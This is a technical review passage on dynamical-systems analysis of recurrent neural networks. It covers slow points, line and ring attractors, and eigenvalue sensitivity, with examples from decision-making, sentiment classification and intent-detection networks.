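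Mante and colleagues explained this with an approximate line attractor and a "selection vector". They looked for slow points with the sensory inputs off and the context input on. In each context the slow points formed a curve with a stable fixed point near each end, one for each choice. The network is continuous-time, and its linearization at each slow point had one eigenvalue near 0 and the rest well below 0. The right eigenvector of the slow mode pointed along the curve, as on a line attractor.

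The selection vector is the left eigenvector ℓ of the slow mode, so a brief input in direction b eventually moves the state along the curve by about ℓᵀb. In the motion context, ℓ is nearly orthogonal to the colour input, so colour pushes the state off the curve and the state relaxes back to roughly where it was. The context input changes ℓ, so the sensory inputs can stay the same in both contexts.

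This mechanism needs a non-normal Jacobian. If ℓ and r were aligned, the network could accumulate only the part of an input that already pointed along the choice direction. The recordings from the first monkey make this alignment unlikely, since the motion evidence in them overlapped little with the choice direction.

The account therefore relies on eigenvalues and eigenvectors computed at slow points, and the search for slow points itself affects what those eigenvalues are.

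### What minimizing speed does to the spectrum

For a discrete update rule, the gradient of q, half the squared speed, is

∇q = (J − I)ᵀ(F(h) − h)

An optimizer that runs to convergence stops where this gradient is zero. Suppose it stops at a state that isn't a fixed point, and write v for the remaining velocity F(h) − h. Then (J − I)ᵀv = 0, which is the same as

vᵀJ = vᵀ

So J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, with left eigenvector v. Sussillo and Barak give the continuous-time version, where the eigenvalue is 0, and say that this is the most common kind of local minimum in high-dimensional networks. Therefore, whatever the task, the Jacobian at every local minimum of q with nonzero speed has the eigenvalue that people usually interpret as perfect memory.

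The speed doesn't even have to be low. Sussillo and Barak illustrate such a minimum with a system of two variables:

ẋ₁ = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂

For negative a, the system has two fixed points, one stable and one unstable, which merge at a = 0 in a saddle-node bifurcation. For positive a there are no fixed points, but q still has a local minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), which the paper calls a ghost. The Jacobian there is [−1, 1; 1, −1] for every a, with eigenvalues 0 and −2 (the paper prints −√2 for the second). At a = 0.3, the value plotted in the paper, the speed at the ghost is 0.21, while the first eigenvalue is still exactly 0.

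An even simpler case has one variable:

F(x) = x + e + x², with e = 0.0001

At x = 0 the derivative is 1 and q = e²/2 = 5 × 10⁻⁹, so a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ would count this state as a fixed point. But there is no real fixed point, because it would require x² = −0.0001. The state moves by e + x² at each step, so it approaches x = 0 from the left, slows down, and leaves on the right. The passage takes about π/√e, or 314 steps, although the time constant computed at x = 0 is infinite.

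Many searches stop as soon as q falls below the cutoff, before reaching a minimum. Here, such a search would accept any state within 0.0064 of zero, with eigenvalues from 0.987 to 1.013. On a plot, these states would look like a short line attractor.

In this example, the eigenvalue of 1 describes fairly well how a small displacement evolves over a few dozen steps, but it doesn't show whether the state itself stays in place. Two states that start at 0 and 0.001 are 0.0014 apart after 50 steps, so the network keeps the difference between them for a while. Over the same 50 steps, both states drift by more than 0.005, several times that difference.

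When J is non-normal, the speed at the minimum can also be misleading. Take a network with a local minimum of q where the Jacobian is

J = [1, 10; 0, 0.8]

The eigenvalue 1 has right eigenvector (1, 0) and a left eigenvector proportional to (1, 50), so its condition number is about 50. The remaining velocity at the minimum must lie along the left eigenvector, so it is almost entirely in unit 2. Suppose its length is 0.0001. In the linear approximation, unit 2 settles within about 20 steps at a displacement of 0.0005. Unit 1 receives ten times that displacement as input, so it then moves by 0.005 at every step, fifty times the speed the search found.

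More generally, in the linear approximation, if the other modes decay, a state released at such a minimum ends up drifting along the right eigenvector at the reported speed multiplied by the eigenvalue condition number. A low q therefore guarantees slow drift only if that condition number is modest, and reporting the two numbers together would take little effort.

### The distance to a true fixed point

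If q is small but not zero, a fixed point may still exist close by. To estimate where, suppose h + d is an exact fixed point and expand F to first order:

h + d = F(h + d) ≈ F(h) + Jd

Solving for d gives

d ≈ (I − J)⁻¹(F(h) − h)

This is one step of Newton's method. The displacement can be as long as the speed multiplied by the norm of (I − J)⁻¹, which is the resolvent at z = 1. That norm is large when J has an eigenvalue close to 1 or is strongly non-normal.

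Suppose the speed is 0.00014, just within a cutoff of 10⁻⁸. If the slowest eigenvalue is 0.999 and the velocity lies along its mode, the estimated fixed point is 0.14 away. In a tanh network, the Jacobian depends on the slopes of the units, and a unit that moves from 0.9 to 0.76 more than doubles its slope, from 0.19 to 0.42. The Jacobian at the slow point may therefore be a poor approximation to the one at the fixed point.

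Non-normality can have the same effect without any slow eigenvalue. For the matrix A = [0.9, 10; 0, 0.8] from the previous section, the norm of (I − A)⁻¹ is about 500, and a velocity of 0.0001 in unit 2 puts the estimated fixed point 0.05 away. For the diagonal matrix with the same eigenvalues, a velocity of that size gives the same q but puts the estimated fixed point at most 0.001 away.

At a local minimum of q with nonzero speed, the estimate is undefined. I − J has no inverse there, and (I − J)d = v has no solution, because multiplying both sides by vᵀ gives 0 on the left and ‖v‖² on the right. Slightly to one side of the minimum, the equation has a solution, but the resulting estimate can be wrong. In the one-variable example at x = −0.005, the eigenvalue is 0.99 and the formula gives d = 0.0125, which would put a fixed point at 0.0075, where none exists.

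Kantorovich's theorem on Newton's method gives a way to check whether an exact fixed point exists near h. Let β be the norm of (I − J)⁻¹, let η be the length of the estimated d, and let L be the most that J can change per unit of distance near h. If βLη is at most ½, an exact fixed point exists within 2η of h. At x = −0.005 the product is 100 × 2 × 0.0125 = 2.5, so the test correctly does not certify a fixed point, although failing the test doesn't prove that none exists. Computing L for a large network takes some work, and continuing with Newton's method until the speed reaches machine precision will often show whether there is a fixed point.

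### Slow curves that belong to a fixed point

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), including Mante, returned to the decision task with a different tool, spectral submanifolds. They used these to describe the dynamics of a 100-unit tanh network from an earlier study by Krause.

The idea starts from a linear system. If the state starts on an eigenvector, it stays on the line through that eigenvector, so the line is invariant. In a nonlinear system the line bends into a curve that touches the eigenvector at the fixed point, and there are usually many such curves. For example, take

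ẋ = −0.4x

ẏ = −y + x²

The fixed point is at the origin, x is the slow variable, and y decays faster. For any constant C, a state on the curve y = 5x² + C|x|^2.5 stays on it. All these curves are tangent to the x-axis at the origin, but only the one with C = 0 has a third derivative there. This smoothest curve is the spectral submanifold of the slow mode.

The theory guarantees that such a curve exists and is unique in its smoothness class if the eigenvalues are not resonant, which roughly means that the decay rates outside the chosen modes are not whole-number combinations of the rates inside. With two slow modes, the curve becomes a surface. The curve or surface is useful because it extends beyond the neighbourhood where the linear approximation holds, so it can contain several fixed points or a limit cycle. Nearby states converge to it quickly, and in the case of a curve, one equation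 in one variable then describes the motion of all 100 units.

Marraffa and colleagues fit one polynomial to the shape of the curve and another to the speed along it, using simulated trajectories of the network. They take the fixed point that anchors the curve from the network's equations.

### One stable fixed point with the input off, two with it on

The network starts each trial near zero and receives only the context input before the stimulus. Marraffa and colleagues found one stable fixed point in the region it explores then. One eigenvalue there is much closer to 0 than the rest, which gives a one-dimensional slow submanifold. States near zero move quickly onto this curve and then slowly along it towards the fixed point. According to them, the slow points that Mante and colleagues took for a line attractor are states on this curve.

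Before the stimulus, the network also has two other stable fixed points, one for each choice, but no trajectory gets near them. "One stable fixed point" is therefore accurate only for the region that trajectories visit in that part of the trial.

When the sensory inputs are on and the stimulus is clear, the network has two stable fixed points and an unstable one between them, with a single unstable eigenvalue. The curve that carries the dynamics is now the unstable manifold of the middle point, the set of states that lead away from it. States on opposite sides of this point lead to different choices. The relevant input moves the unstable point along the curve, which enlarges the region of states that lead to the correct choice until it includes the network's usual starting states.

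To connect the two pictures, Marraffa and colleagues varied the relevant input from −0.15 to 0.15 and followed the fixed points. The two choice states stayed almost where they were. Between inputs of about −0.015 and 0.020, they found four saddle-node bifurcations. Two of these each create a pair of fixed points, one stable and one unstable, and the other two each destroy such a pair. The central stable point exists only in this narrow range. The weakest stimuli used in training, ±0.009, fall inside it, so the simple picture of one boundary between two choices may not apply to the hardest trials.

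The reduced models reproduce the network's trajectories well:

| Condition | Curve | Error in the shape | Error in the trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory input on | Unstable manifold of the middle point | about 0.007 | about 0.03 |
| Sensory input off | Slowest submanifold of the central stable point | about 0.05 | about 0.05 |

The shape error is the mean distance between test trajectories and their projections onto the fitted curve. The trajectory error measures how well the one-variable model reconstructs the full motion.

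These errors are good evidence that one dimension is enough, but weaker evidence about the number of fixed points. Where the speed is close to zero, a tiny error in the polynomial can add or remove a pair of fixed points, as happens in the map x → x + e + x² when e changes sign. The count is still fairly secure, because Marraffa and colleagues also found the fixed points by solving the full equations numerically. They don't establish how typical this network is. The four bifurcations come from one set of weights, and training from another seed could give a different sequence.

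### Why the eigenvalues looked like a line attractor

Mante and colleagues could have computed every eigenvalue correctly and still have had a curve with only a few fixed points on it. Let p(s) be an invariant curve, and let g(s) be the rate at which the state moves along it, so that in continuous time F(p(s)) = g(s)p′(s). Differentiating with respect to s gives

Jp′ = g′p′ + gp″

When the motion is slow and the curve bends gently, the last term is negligible, so the tangent p′ is almost a right eigenvector of J, with eigenvalue g′(s). On an exact line attractor, g is zero everywhere, so g′ is too. But g′ is also small on any stretch where the speed is low and changes gradually.

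Because g is zero at two neighbouring fixed points, it has an extreme value between them, where g′ is 0. The network moves fastest on that stretch at this state, so an eigenvalue of 0 can occur where the network is far from stationary. With the sensory input off, the decision network has three stable fixed points on a single curve. There must be at least two unstable ones between them, so the eigenvalue along the curve must pass through 0 at least four times.

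How much the distinction matters depends on the time constant at the central fixed point. If it is much longer than a trial, the state barely decays and the line attractor is a good approximation, but if it is comparable to a trial, the network gradually loses the evidence it has accumulated. Switching off the sensory input halfway through a stimulus would test this directly. On a line attractor, the state would stay where it was when the input stopped. With a central stable point, the state would move back towards the middle unless it had already passed the unstable point, in which case it would continue to a choice.

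Little in the training required the network to hold a partial total of the evidence without sensory input. In the protocol that Marraffa and colleagues describe, the target output is constant before the stimulus, and a stable fixed point is a simple way to produce a constant output. Once the stimulus starts, the sensory inputs stay on.

They also argue that the direction of the input vector does not by itself determine the choice. At a relevant input of 0.036, the vector's projection onto the slow curve points towards the wrong choice, but the network still chooses correctly. This fits poorly with a simple account in which each input pushes the state along a line, but it is less clear whether it contradicts the selection-vector account. The fitting software projects orthogonally onto the tangent of the curve, so if the published arrows use the same projection, they show rᵀb. The selection-vector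 account depends on ℓᵀb, which can have the opposite sign in a non-normal network.

A stronger reason to prefer the new account is that a sustained input changes where the fixed points are, as well as pushing the state. Marraffa and colleagues gave the two sensory inputs opposite signs and gradually changed the context input from one setting to the other. The number and stability of the fixed points stayed the same, but the boundary between the two choices moved, and states near zero switched sides halfway through. When they varied the irrelevant input instead, the motion along the curve hardly changed. The new account therefore explains selection as well as accumulation.

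### Whether it is legitimate to linearize at a slow point

Marraffa and colleagues raise three objections to the standard method. They consider the cutoff on q subjective. They also say that linear approximations are valid near fixed points but not near slow points. Finally, they argue that even around a hyperbolic fixed point, the region where the linear approximation holds cannot contain a second isolated fixed point, so the approximation can't describe a choice between two fixed points.

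The last objection is right for this task, where the network decides by ending up at one stable point instead of the other. The objection to slow points is too sweeping, because Sussillo and Barak never claimed that the linear system at a slow point is equivalent to the network for all time. They include the remaining velocity as a constant and require the linear term to outweigh both that constant and the quadratic term, which is true only for displacements that are neither too small nor too large.

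They also tested the approximation on their 100-unit averaging network, which has a sheet of slow points. They replaced the network with a succession of linear systems, each taken at the nearest of 2,000 slow points, and compared how the two responded to an input pulse. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous pulse into the older slot. So linear systems taken at slow points can describe a single transition reasonably well.

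But the conditions are least helpful in the direction that matters for memory. At a local minimum of q with nonzero speed, the linear term is zero for any displacement along the slow right eigenvector, so it can't exceed the constant. Near such a minimum, there may be no displacement that meets both conditions. In the one-variable example at x = −0.005, the linear term exceeds the constant only for displacements above 0.0125 and the quadratic term only for displacements below 0.01.

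Across the curve, where displacements decay quickly, the conditions are easy to meet. Linearizing at slow points is therefore good evidence that the curve attracts nearby states, but poor evidence that the state stays in place along it. Failing the conditions along the curve doesn't rule out a line attractor, because an exact line attractor also has a zero linear term along the line and so fails them too. Distinguishing a line of fixed points from a few isolated ones takes either long simulations or a search that finds the fixed points exactly.

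### Exact fixed points in piecewise-linear networks

Exact answers are available for networks built from ReLU units. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), consider networks of the form

z(t) = Az(t−1) + W max(z(t−1), 0) + b

where A is diagonal and b is a constant. Once we know which units are positive, the rule is linear. With M units there are 2^M such regions, and in each of them the only candidate for a fixed point is

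z = (I − A − WD)⁻¹b

where D has a 1 on the diagonal for every positive unit and a 0 for the others. If the signs of the solution match D, it is a genuine fixed point, exact up to rounding. If they don't match, the solution is only virtual, because it lies in a region where a different linear rule applies.

Trying every region is impossible for large M, so Eisenmann and colleagues start from a random region and solve for its candidate. If the candidate is virtual, they move to the region that contains it and solve again. They restart many times. The procedure also finds cycles, and in their tests it needed far fewer attempts than an exhaustive search.

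They prove that the search takes at most linear time under conditions that include ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ < 1. In a network that meets this condition, any two states move closer together at every step, so there is only one fixed point. The proof doesn't cover networks with saddles or several memories, which are the ones of interest here. In general, the search will almost surely find every fixed point given enough restarts, but nobody knows in advance how many are enough. The region-jumping search in the low-rank comparison described earlier missed some fixed points.

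If I − A − WD has no inverse, Eisenmann and colleagues note, the network is either at a bifurcation or has a continuous set of fixed points. One unit is enough to show how much depends on the constant:

z(t) = 0.5z(t−1) + 0.5 max(z(t−1), 0) + b

For positive z the slope is exactly 1. What happens next depends on b:

- If b = 0, every positive state is a fixed point, and the unit has half a line attractor.
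- If b = 0.0001, there is no fixed point anywhere, and the state creeps upwards forever.
- If b = −0.0001, there is a single stable fixed point at −0.0002, and every positive state slides down to it.

The eigenvalue is 1 at every positive state in all three cases, and q is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹. With b = −0.0001, a state that starts at 1 takes about 10,000 steps to reach the fixed point. Over a trial of 100 steps it loses a hundredth of its value, so the network would look like a line attractor.

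These methods don't apply directly to the decision network because its tanh units are smooth. But they could be used to study the same question in a ReLU network trained on the same task, where a solver could list the fixed points without a cutoff on speed.

### A slow curve without a continuum of fixed points

A one-dimensional slow structure survives the reanalysis. Marraffa and colleagues show that an attracting curve persists over the whole range of the relevant input, even though fixed points appear and vanish on it. Their argument uses a theorem by Fenichel that a small smooth change to a system deforms a curve but doesn't destroy it if states approach the curve faster than they contract along it. They checked this condition from the eigenvalues at the fixed points across the range of inputs, and dealt separately with the input at which a new pair of fixed points appears. The condition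 requires a spectral gap, which is much less sensitive to small changes than an eigenvalue of exactly 0.

Almost any small change to the weights would destroy the continuum of fixed points, because the continuum requires g to be zero along the whole curve and the change would make g nonzero somewhere. The same problem arises for the ring of fixed points in networks that remember an angle.

Sussillo and Barak had already seen something similar when they deliberately damaged their averaging network by adding random noise to its recurrent weights. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.006 in the example they examined. The sheet of slow points stayed in roughly the same place, but the speed rose at every point on it and the stored values began to drift. The mean squared error of the output still averaged less than 0.01, so the network could tolerate the loss of precision.

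These results don't settle how the monkeys' prefrontal cortex makes the decision, and researchers who fit models to the recordings have reached different answers. *Recurrent dynamics of prefrontal cortex during context-dependent decision-making* (2020) matched each model neuron to a recorded one and found a grid of fixed points for the different stimulus conditions instead of a one-dimensional line attractor. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted linear models and found two that performed equally well. In one, the recurrent dynamics change with context and amplify the inputs transiently, while in the other, context slightly changes the inputs themselves.

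It is equally uncertain whether the selection vector describes the brain. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (2025) cites work with rats which concluded that researchers can't use existing recordings to distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change in the sensory input. Anyone with a trained network's weights can compute ℓ and check, but for the brain, researchers would have to infer ℓ from a fitted Jacobian, and models that fit the recordings equally well can differ in what changes between contexts.

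## Sentiment classifiers: an eigenvalue near one read as memory for evidence

A network that classifies a review as positive or negative also has to accumulate evidence, often over a hundred words or more. In their sentiment study, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four architectures on this task: vanilla networks, GRUs, LSTMs and a simpler gated design called the Update Gate RNN. They used three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The networks read one token (roughly a word) at each step.

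Maheswaranathan and colleagues' main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions account for about 90% of the variance in its state. Positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions, while neutral words hardly move it. With the input set to zero, they found about 500 slow points for each architecture, and in this LSTM the points lie along a curve. At these points, the slowest mode has a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, the next two have time constants of about 100, and the rest are faster. The average Yelp review is about 175 words long, so only a few modes can retain anything from its opening. They conclude that the network keeps a running total of the evidence on an approximate line attractor.

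### How an error in the eigenvalue changes the time constant

When λ is close to 1, the time constant τ = 1/|log|λ|| is roughly 1/|1 − λ|, so a small error δ in λ changes τ by about τ²δ. An error of 0.0005 changes a time constant of 100 steps by about 5 steps, but one of 1,000 steps by about 500.

The table shows how much of the first word's effect remains at the end of a 175-word review, assuming each step multiplies that effect by λ.

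| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Effect of the first word left after 175 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 17% |
| 0.9985 | 666 | 77% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 84% |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 | 92% |
| 1 | infinite | 100% |
| 1.001 | 1,000 | 119% |

An error of 0.0005 either way from 0.999 gives a time constant of 666 or 2,000, a threefold range. The effect on the review is much smaller, since between 77% and 92% of the first word's contribution survives to the end. The formula also takes an absolute value, so a plot of time constants doesn't distinguish a mode that grows by a thousandth at each step, as in the last row, from one that shrinks by a thousandth.

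Rounding is unlikely to cause an error of 0.0005, but a small change of state easily could. If all 128 units of a vanilla tanh network are at 0.5, raising each by 0.0004 lowers each slope by about 0.05%. An eigenvalue near one then falls by about 0.0005, although the state has moved by only 0.0045. The effects of changes in different units can cancel, as they must along an exact line attractor, so this example shows only that such an error is possible.

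### Why "outlasts the document" is a safer claim

The time constant exceeds 175 steps if the eigenvalue is above 0.9943. An estimate of 0.999 leaves a margin of 0.0047, more than nine times the error that makes the time constant uncertain by a factor of three. Exact marginal stability requires an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which leaves no margin for error. A numerical calculation can show that an eigenvalue is very close to 1 but can't prove that it equals 1. A search that stops at a local minimum of q also produces an eigenvalue of 1, even where there is no fixed point.

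Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the slowest time constant varies along the curve of fixed points, from hundreds to thousands of tokens. A range from 300 to 3,000, for example, would correspond to eigenvalues from 0.9967 to 0.9997. Any time constant in that range is long enough to retain evidence through a review of average length, but a single value quoted for the whole network would be off by a large factor at many of the points.

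The claim is safer for shorter documents. In a review of 1,000 words, an eigenvalue of 0.9985 would preserve 22% of the first word's effect, and 0.9995 would preserve 61%. Aitken and colleagues, who extended the method to tasks with more than two classes, compare the time constants with the average document length in each dataset. Their news descriptions average 35 words and their Yelp reviews 143, so a time constant of 60 steps would be long for the news descriptions and short for the reviews. In networks that sort text into three unordered classes, they find two slow modes that decay little over an average document, while most of the other modes decay within a few tokens.

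Such a count is more robust than any one time constant if the gap is wide, but a logarithmic plot can make the gap look wider than it is. In the Yelp LSTM, time constants of 1,000 and 100 differ by a factor of ten, but the corresponding eigenvalues are about 0.999 and 0.990. Possible shifts in the eigenvalues should be compared with this difference of 0.009, and if J is non-normal, they can be much larger than the error in J that causes them. If the slow eigenvalue had a condition number of 100, a change of about 0.00005 in J could shift it by the full margin of 0.0047.

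Setting the input to zero also limits the analysis, because each word changes the gates in a gated network and therefore the Jacobian. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average word vector as the constant input and got the same results, but that vector is almost zero, so the check is weak. A single word that shrank the stored total by 15% would reduce it as much as about 160 steps at an eigenvalue of 0.999. The zero-input eigenvalue describes what happens between informative words, and it needs support from tests on real text.

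### What the two eigenvectors add

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also checked the slow mode's right eigenvector. At nearly every slow point, it aligns with the main direction of the curve far more closely than random directions do. The curve also aligns with the readout weights, which convert the state into a classification. The slow eigenvalue therefore belongs to the direction in which the network stores its answer, not to a mode unrelated to the task.

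This check also partly helps with approximate fixed points, but any gently bending slow curve would pass it, as the decision network showed. The alignment is therefore good evidence for a slow manifold but can't establish a continuum of fixed points.

The left eigenvector ℓ accounts for non-normality, because it also captures the effect of words that enter the slow mode from a direction other than the right eigenvector. The product ℓᵀBx is the amount that an input word x adds to the slow mode, where B is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input. Averaged over 100 words of each kind, this product is near zero for neutral words and larger in magnitude for positive and negative words, with opposite signs. The pattern holds at all the slow points.

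These two checks show which evidence the network stores and where, but not how accurate the eigenvalue is. Maheswaranathan and colleagues scale each right eigenvector r to length 1 and take the left eigenvectors ℓ from the inverse of the eigenvector matrix, which makes ℓᵀr = 1 and the length of ℓ equal to the eigenvalue condition number. They had already computed ℓ at every point, so reporting its length would have shown how much an error in J could move each slow eigenvalue.

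### A linear model that is good for one step

To test the linearization, Maheswaranathan and colleagues took each state the LSTM visited while reading test reviews, found the nearest slow point, and used the linear system there to predict the next state. The error was around 10% of the length of the true next state. This test directly addresses the use of approximate fixed points, because it measures how well a Jacobian taken at a slow point predicts updates from the states the LSTM visits.

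An error of 10% can be larger than the effect of most single words on the state. In the paper's plots, the states spread over about 8 units on either side of zero, and single words move the state by up to about 0.3. For a state of length 5, a 10% error is 0.5. Since the state changes little from one word to the next, even a rule that predicted no change might have a small relative error. Comparing the 10% with that rule's error would have made the test more informative.

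Over many steps the errors accumulate and the trajectories diverge. The linearized LSTM was also much worse at classifying reviews than the original, although a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. The linear system derived from the Jacobian is therefore too inaccurate to run for a whole review. Inferring a time constant of 1,000 tokens from it means extrapolating to far more steps than it can reproduce.

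Maheswaranathan and colleagues also simulated the full LSTM without input, starting from random states it had visited during the task. In every case, the speed relative to the length of the state approached zero within a few steps. This confirms, without relying on any eigenvalue, that the slow region attracts nearby states. It is weaker evidence about drift along the curve, which could be slow enough to look like zero.

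### How far away a true fixed point could be

The threshold on q limits that drift. What follows is a rough calculation from the published threshold and plots, not a result of the study. The eigenvalue plots for the Yelp LSTM have an index that runs to 128, which suggests a state of about 128 numbers. With q defined as the squared speed divided by N, a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ allows speeds up to

√(128 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.0011 per step

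If the state kept moving at this speed for the length of an average review, it would drift by about 0.2, a little less than the effect of one strong word. This would rarely change a classification.

The estimated distance to an exact fixed point is less reassuring. If the velocity lies along a mode with eigenvalue 0.999, the distance is 0.0011/0.001, or about 1.1, which is about 7% of the width of the plot and several times the effect of a strong word. Five hundred points spread evenly across the plot would be about 0.03 apart, so an exact fixed point could be much further away than the neighbouring slow points. Many of the 500 probably have q well below the cutoff, which would reduce the distance in proportion to their speed, but a large condition number would increase it.

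The same numbers are also evidence against a uniform time constant of 1,000. If the eigenvalue were 0.999 everywhere along a curve 16 units long, the state would move towards a single fixed point, covering a thousandth of the remaining distance at each step. If that point were in the middle, the speed at the ends would be about 0.008, seven times the limit. So over most of such a curve, the eigenvalue must either be closer to 1 than 0.999 or alternate between stretches below 1 and stretches above 1. In the second case, there could be several isolated fixed points, alternately stable and unstable. This calculation could fail if strong non-normality is combined with a bend in the curve, since the tangent would then be a poorer guide to the eigenvalue.

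Because of these possibilities, the 500 slow points don't show whether the curve contains one fixed point, a handful or a continuum. None of the possibilities would prevent the network from remembering a review.

### Agreement among twelve selected networks

The same pattern appears in all but one of the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset. Maheswaranathan and colleagues note that the exception, the vanilla network trained on Yelp, has an unstable oscillation. This network classified 92.96% of the test reviews correctly, slightly below the 93.37% of a bag-of-words model, which adds up one weight for each word and ignores word order. The gated networks scored between 95.05% and 95.84%.

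On IMDB no network beat the bag-of-words model, and on the Stanford sentences the best network beat it by only half a percentage point. This fits the claim that the networks mostly add up positive and negative words. It may also explain why the architectures agree. If a running total is nearly the best available solution, any network that does well will need one.

For each combination, Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed only the network that performed best on held-out validation data. Agreement across architectures is therefore not evidence about how results vary between random seeds. This selection may have excluded networks that solved the task differently and slightly less well, so we cannot infer from these twelve how often a new GRU trained on Yelp would have the same slow mode. The separate 2019 study of thousands of networks is better suited to that question, though its tasks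 are simpler.

Aitken and colleagues provide a little evidence about seeds. On an artificial language with up to ten classes, they averaged over ten random initializations and found that the number of dimensions in the slow region is close to one less than the number of classes. They also found that a strong penalty on large weights can reduce this number and a weak one can increase it. They don't report a similar average for natural text.

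### Negation and emphasis in the faster modes

A running total can't explain everything the gated networks do, because it ignores word order. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews, which reduced a GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to near that of a bag-of-words model. Shuffling mainly destroys phrases such as "not bad" and "extremely good".

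Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line attractor, and that it returns over the next 5 to 10 steps. The input matrix B, which sets each word's effect on the state, is different while the state is off the line. After "not", for example, a positive word adds less to the running sentiment total or even subtracts from it. A linear system with a fixed B can't do this, because each word adds the same amount whatever came before it. The recurrent eigenvalues can show how long the context lasts, but its effect on the next word depends on how B changes with the state.

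The displacements lie mostly in a plane and decay along its two axes with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. These time constants are much less sensitive to eigenvalue errors than the slow mode's 1,000 tokens. An error of 0.0005 in the corresponding eigenvalue would change 4.3 by about 0.01. Both time constants also come from following the full network after a modifier word, so they don't depend on the linear model.

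At every step, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then removed the part of the state that lay in the three main modifier directions, and accuracy fell about as much as it had after shuffling. The network still added up positive and negative words but no longer responded to modifiers. Removing three random directions had almost no effect. This intervention is stronger evidence that the modifier directions carry context than any eigenvalue spectrum would be.

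They used an artificial language to connect such effects to individual eigenvalues. In it, "extremely" doubles the next word's value and "not" reverses the values of the next four words. They used the left eigenvectors to find the modes that each modifier excites most strongly. For "extremely", this was a very fast mode, number 99 in their list. For "not", it was an oscillating pair, numbers 69 and 70. An analysis limited to the slowest few modes would have missed all three.

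Removing the component along the left eigenvector of mode 99 abolished the effect of "extremely", and removing the components for modes 69 and 70 did the same for "not". Because the Jacobian is non-normal, removing one mode without changing the others requires subtracting r(ℓᵀd) from the displacement d, where ℓ and r are the mode's left and right eigenvectors. Projecting out ℓ instead would also change every other mode whose left eigenvector overlaps with ℓ, so the lost effect might not be due to the named mode alone.

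The follow-up also tests the slow memory more directly. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fed the Yelp GRU a positive or negative word followed by neutral padding tokens. The output fell for about 50 steps and then settled at a lasting value. They traced the fall to two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens, which give the last words of a review extra weight. A slow mode should produce a lasting value, and this one appeared in the full nonlinear network.

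Adding 50 padding tokens to the end of every review changed only about 20 test classifications, or 0.05%. That rules out a substantial drift towards one answer over 50 steps. It is weaker evidence against gradual forgetting, because the classification depends only on the sign of the total, which stays the same as the total shrinks towards the neutral point.

### Saddle points in intent detection

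A similar search on another kind of text produced isolated points instead of a continuous slow region. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained small networks on SNIPS, a dataset of requests to voice assistants. The network has to choose among seven intents, such as playing music or getting a weather forecast. Going by the work of Aitken and colleagues, one would expect a six-dimensional slow region. Starting from more than 25,000 states, the search found these points:

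| Network | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Vanilla, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The cutoff was again 10⁻⁸, but q was defined as half the squared speed, so the speed limit was 0.00014 per step, about an eighth of the estimated limit for the Yelp LSTM. A stricter limit can break an apparent line into separate points, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A search with so many starting states would normally return many points along a slow curve, and this one never found more than 21. The networks are also much smaller, and the requests are far shorter than a Yelp review, so a slow mode is less necessary.

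Whether a fixed point is classified as stable or as a saddle depends on whether each eigenvalue is above or below 1. If the eigenvalues are well away from 1, this classification is more robust than an estimate of a long time constant, because a small error can't change the count of each type. An eigenvalue of 0.9998 or 1.0002 would leave the type of point in doubt. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues report the counts but not how far the eigenvalues are from 1, so it isn't clear which classifications are robust.

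The paper measures accuracy and the dimension of the visited states across ten trained networks of each size, but analyses the fixed points of a network chosen on validation data. The vanilla network with 10 units has five stable points and the one with 16 has four. Here too, the difference could come from the size or the seed.

Even with exact counts, the stable points would not explain the classification. The 16-unit GRU has three stable points, but its final states form seven clusters, one for each intent, so at least four clusters have no stable point of their own. The network outputs its classification when the request ends, before the state has had time to settle, so the output depends on where the words have moved the state by then.

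## Networks that remember an angle: what remains when the ring of fixed points breaks

A running total can be stored as a position on a line, but an angle, such as the direction an animal is facing, returns to its starting value after a full turn. The traditional model for storing an angle is therefore a ring attractor, a closed curve of fixed points that attracts nearby states. Line and ring attractors are both continuous attractors, and almost any change to the weights destroys their continuum of fixed points. In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) examined what remains after such a change, first in theory and then in trained networks.

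### A line attractor with two units

Their smallest example has two units that inhibit each other. In continuous time, each unit decays towards zero and receives a constant input of 1, minus w times the other unit's activity:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − wx₂)

ẋ₂ = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − wx₁)

When w = 1, both rates are zero wherever the two activities add up to 1, so the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) consists entirely of fixed points. The Jacobian there is

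J = [−1, −1; −1, −1]

and its eigenvalues are 0 along the segment and −2 across it. J is symmetric, so both eigenvalues have a condition number of 1, the lowest possible.

The network stores the difference D = x₁ − x₂. While both units are active, subtracting the second equation from the first gives Ḋ = (w − 1)D. The table shows what happens to a stored difference of 0.5 when w changes by 1%.

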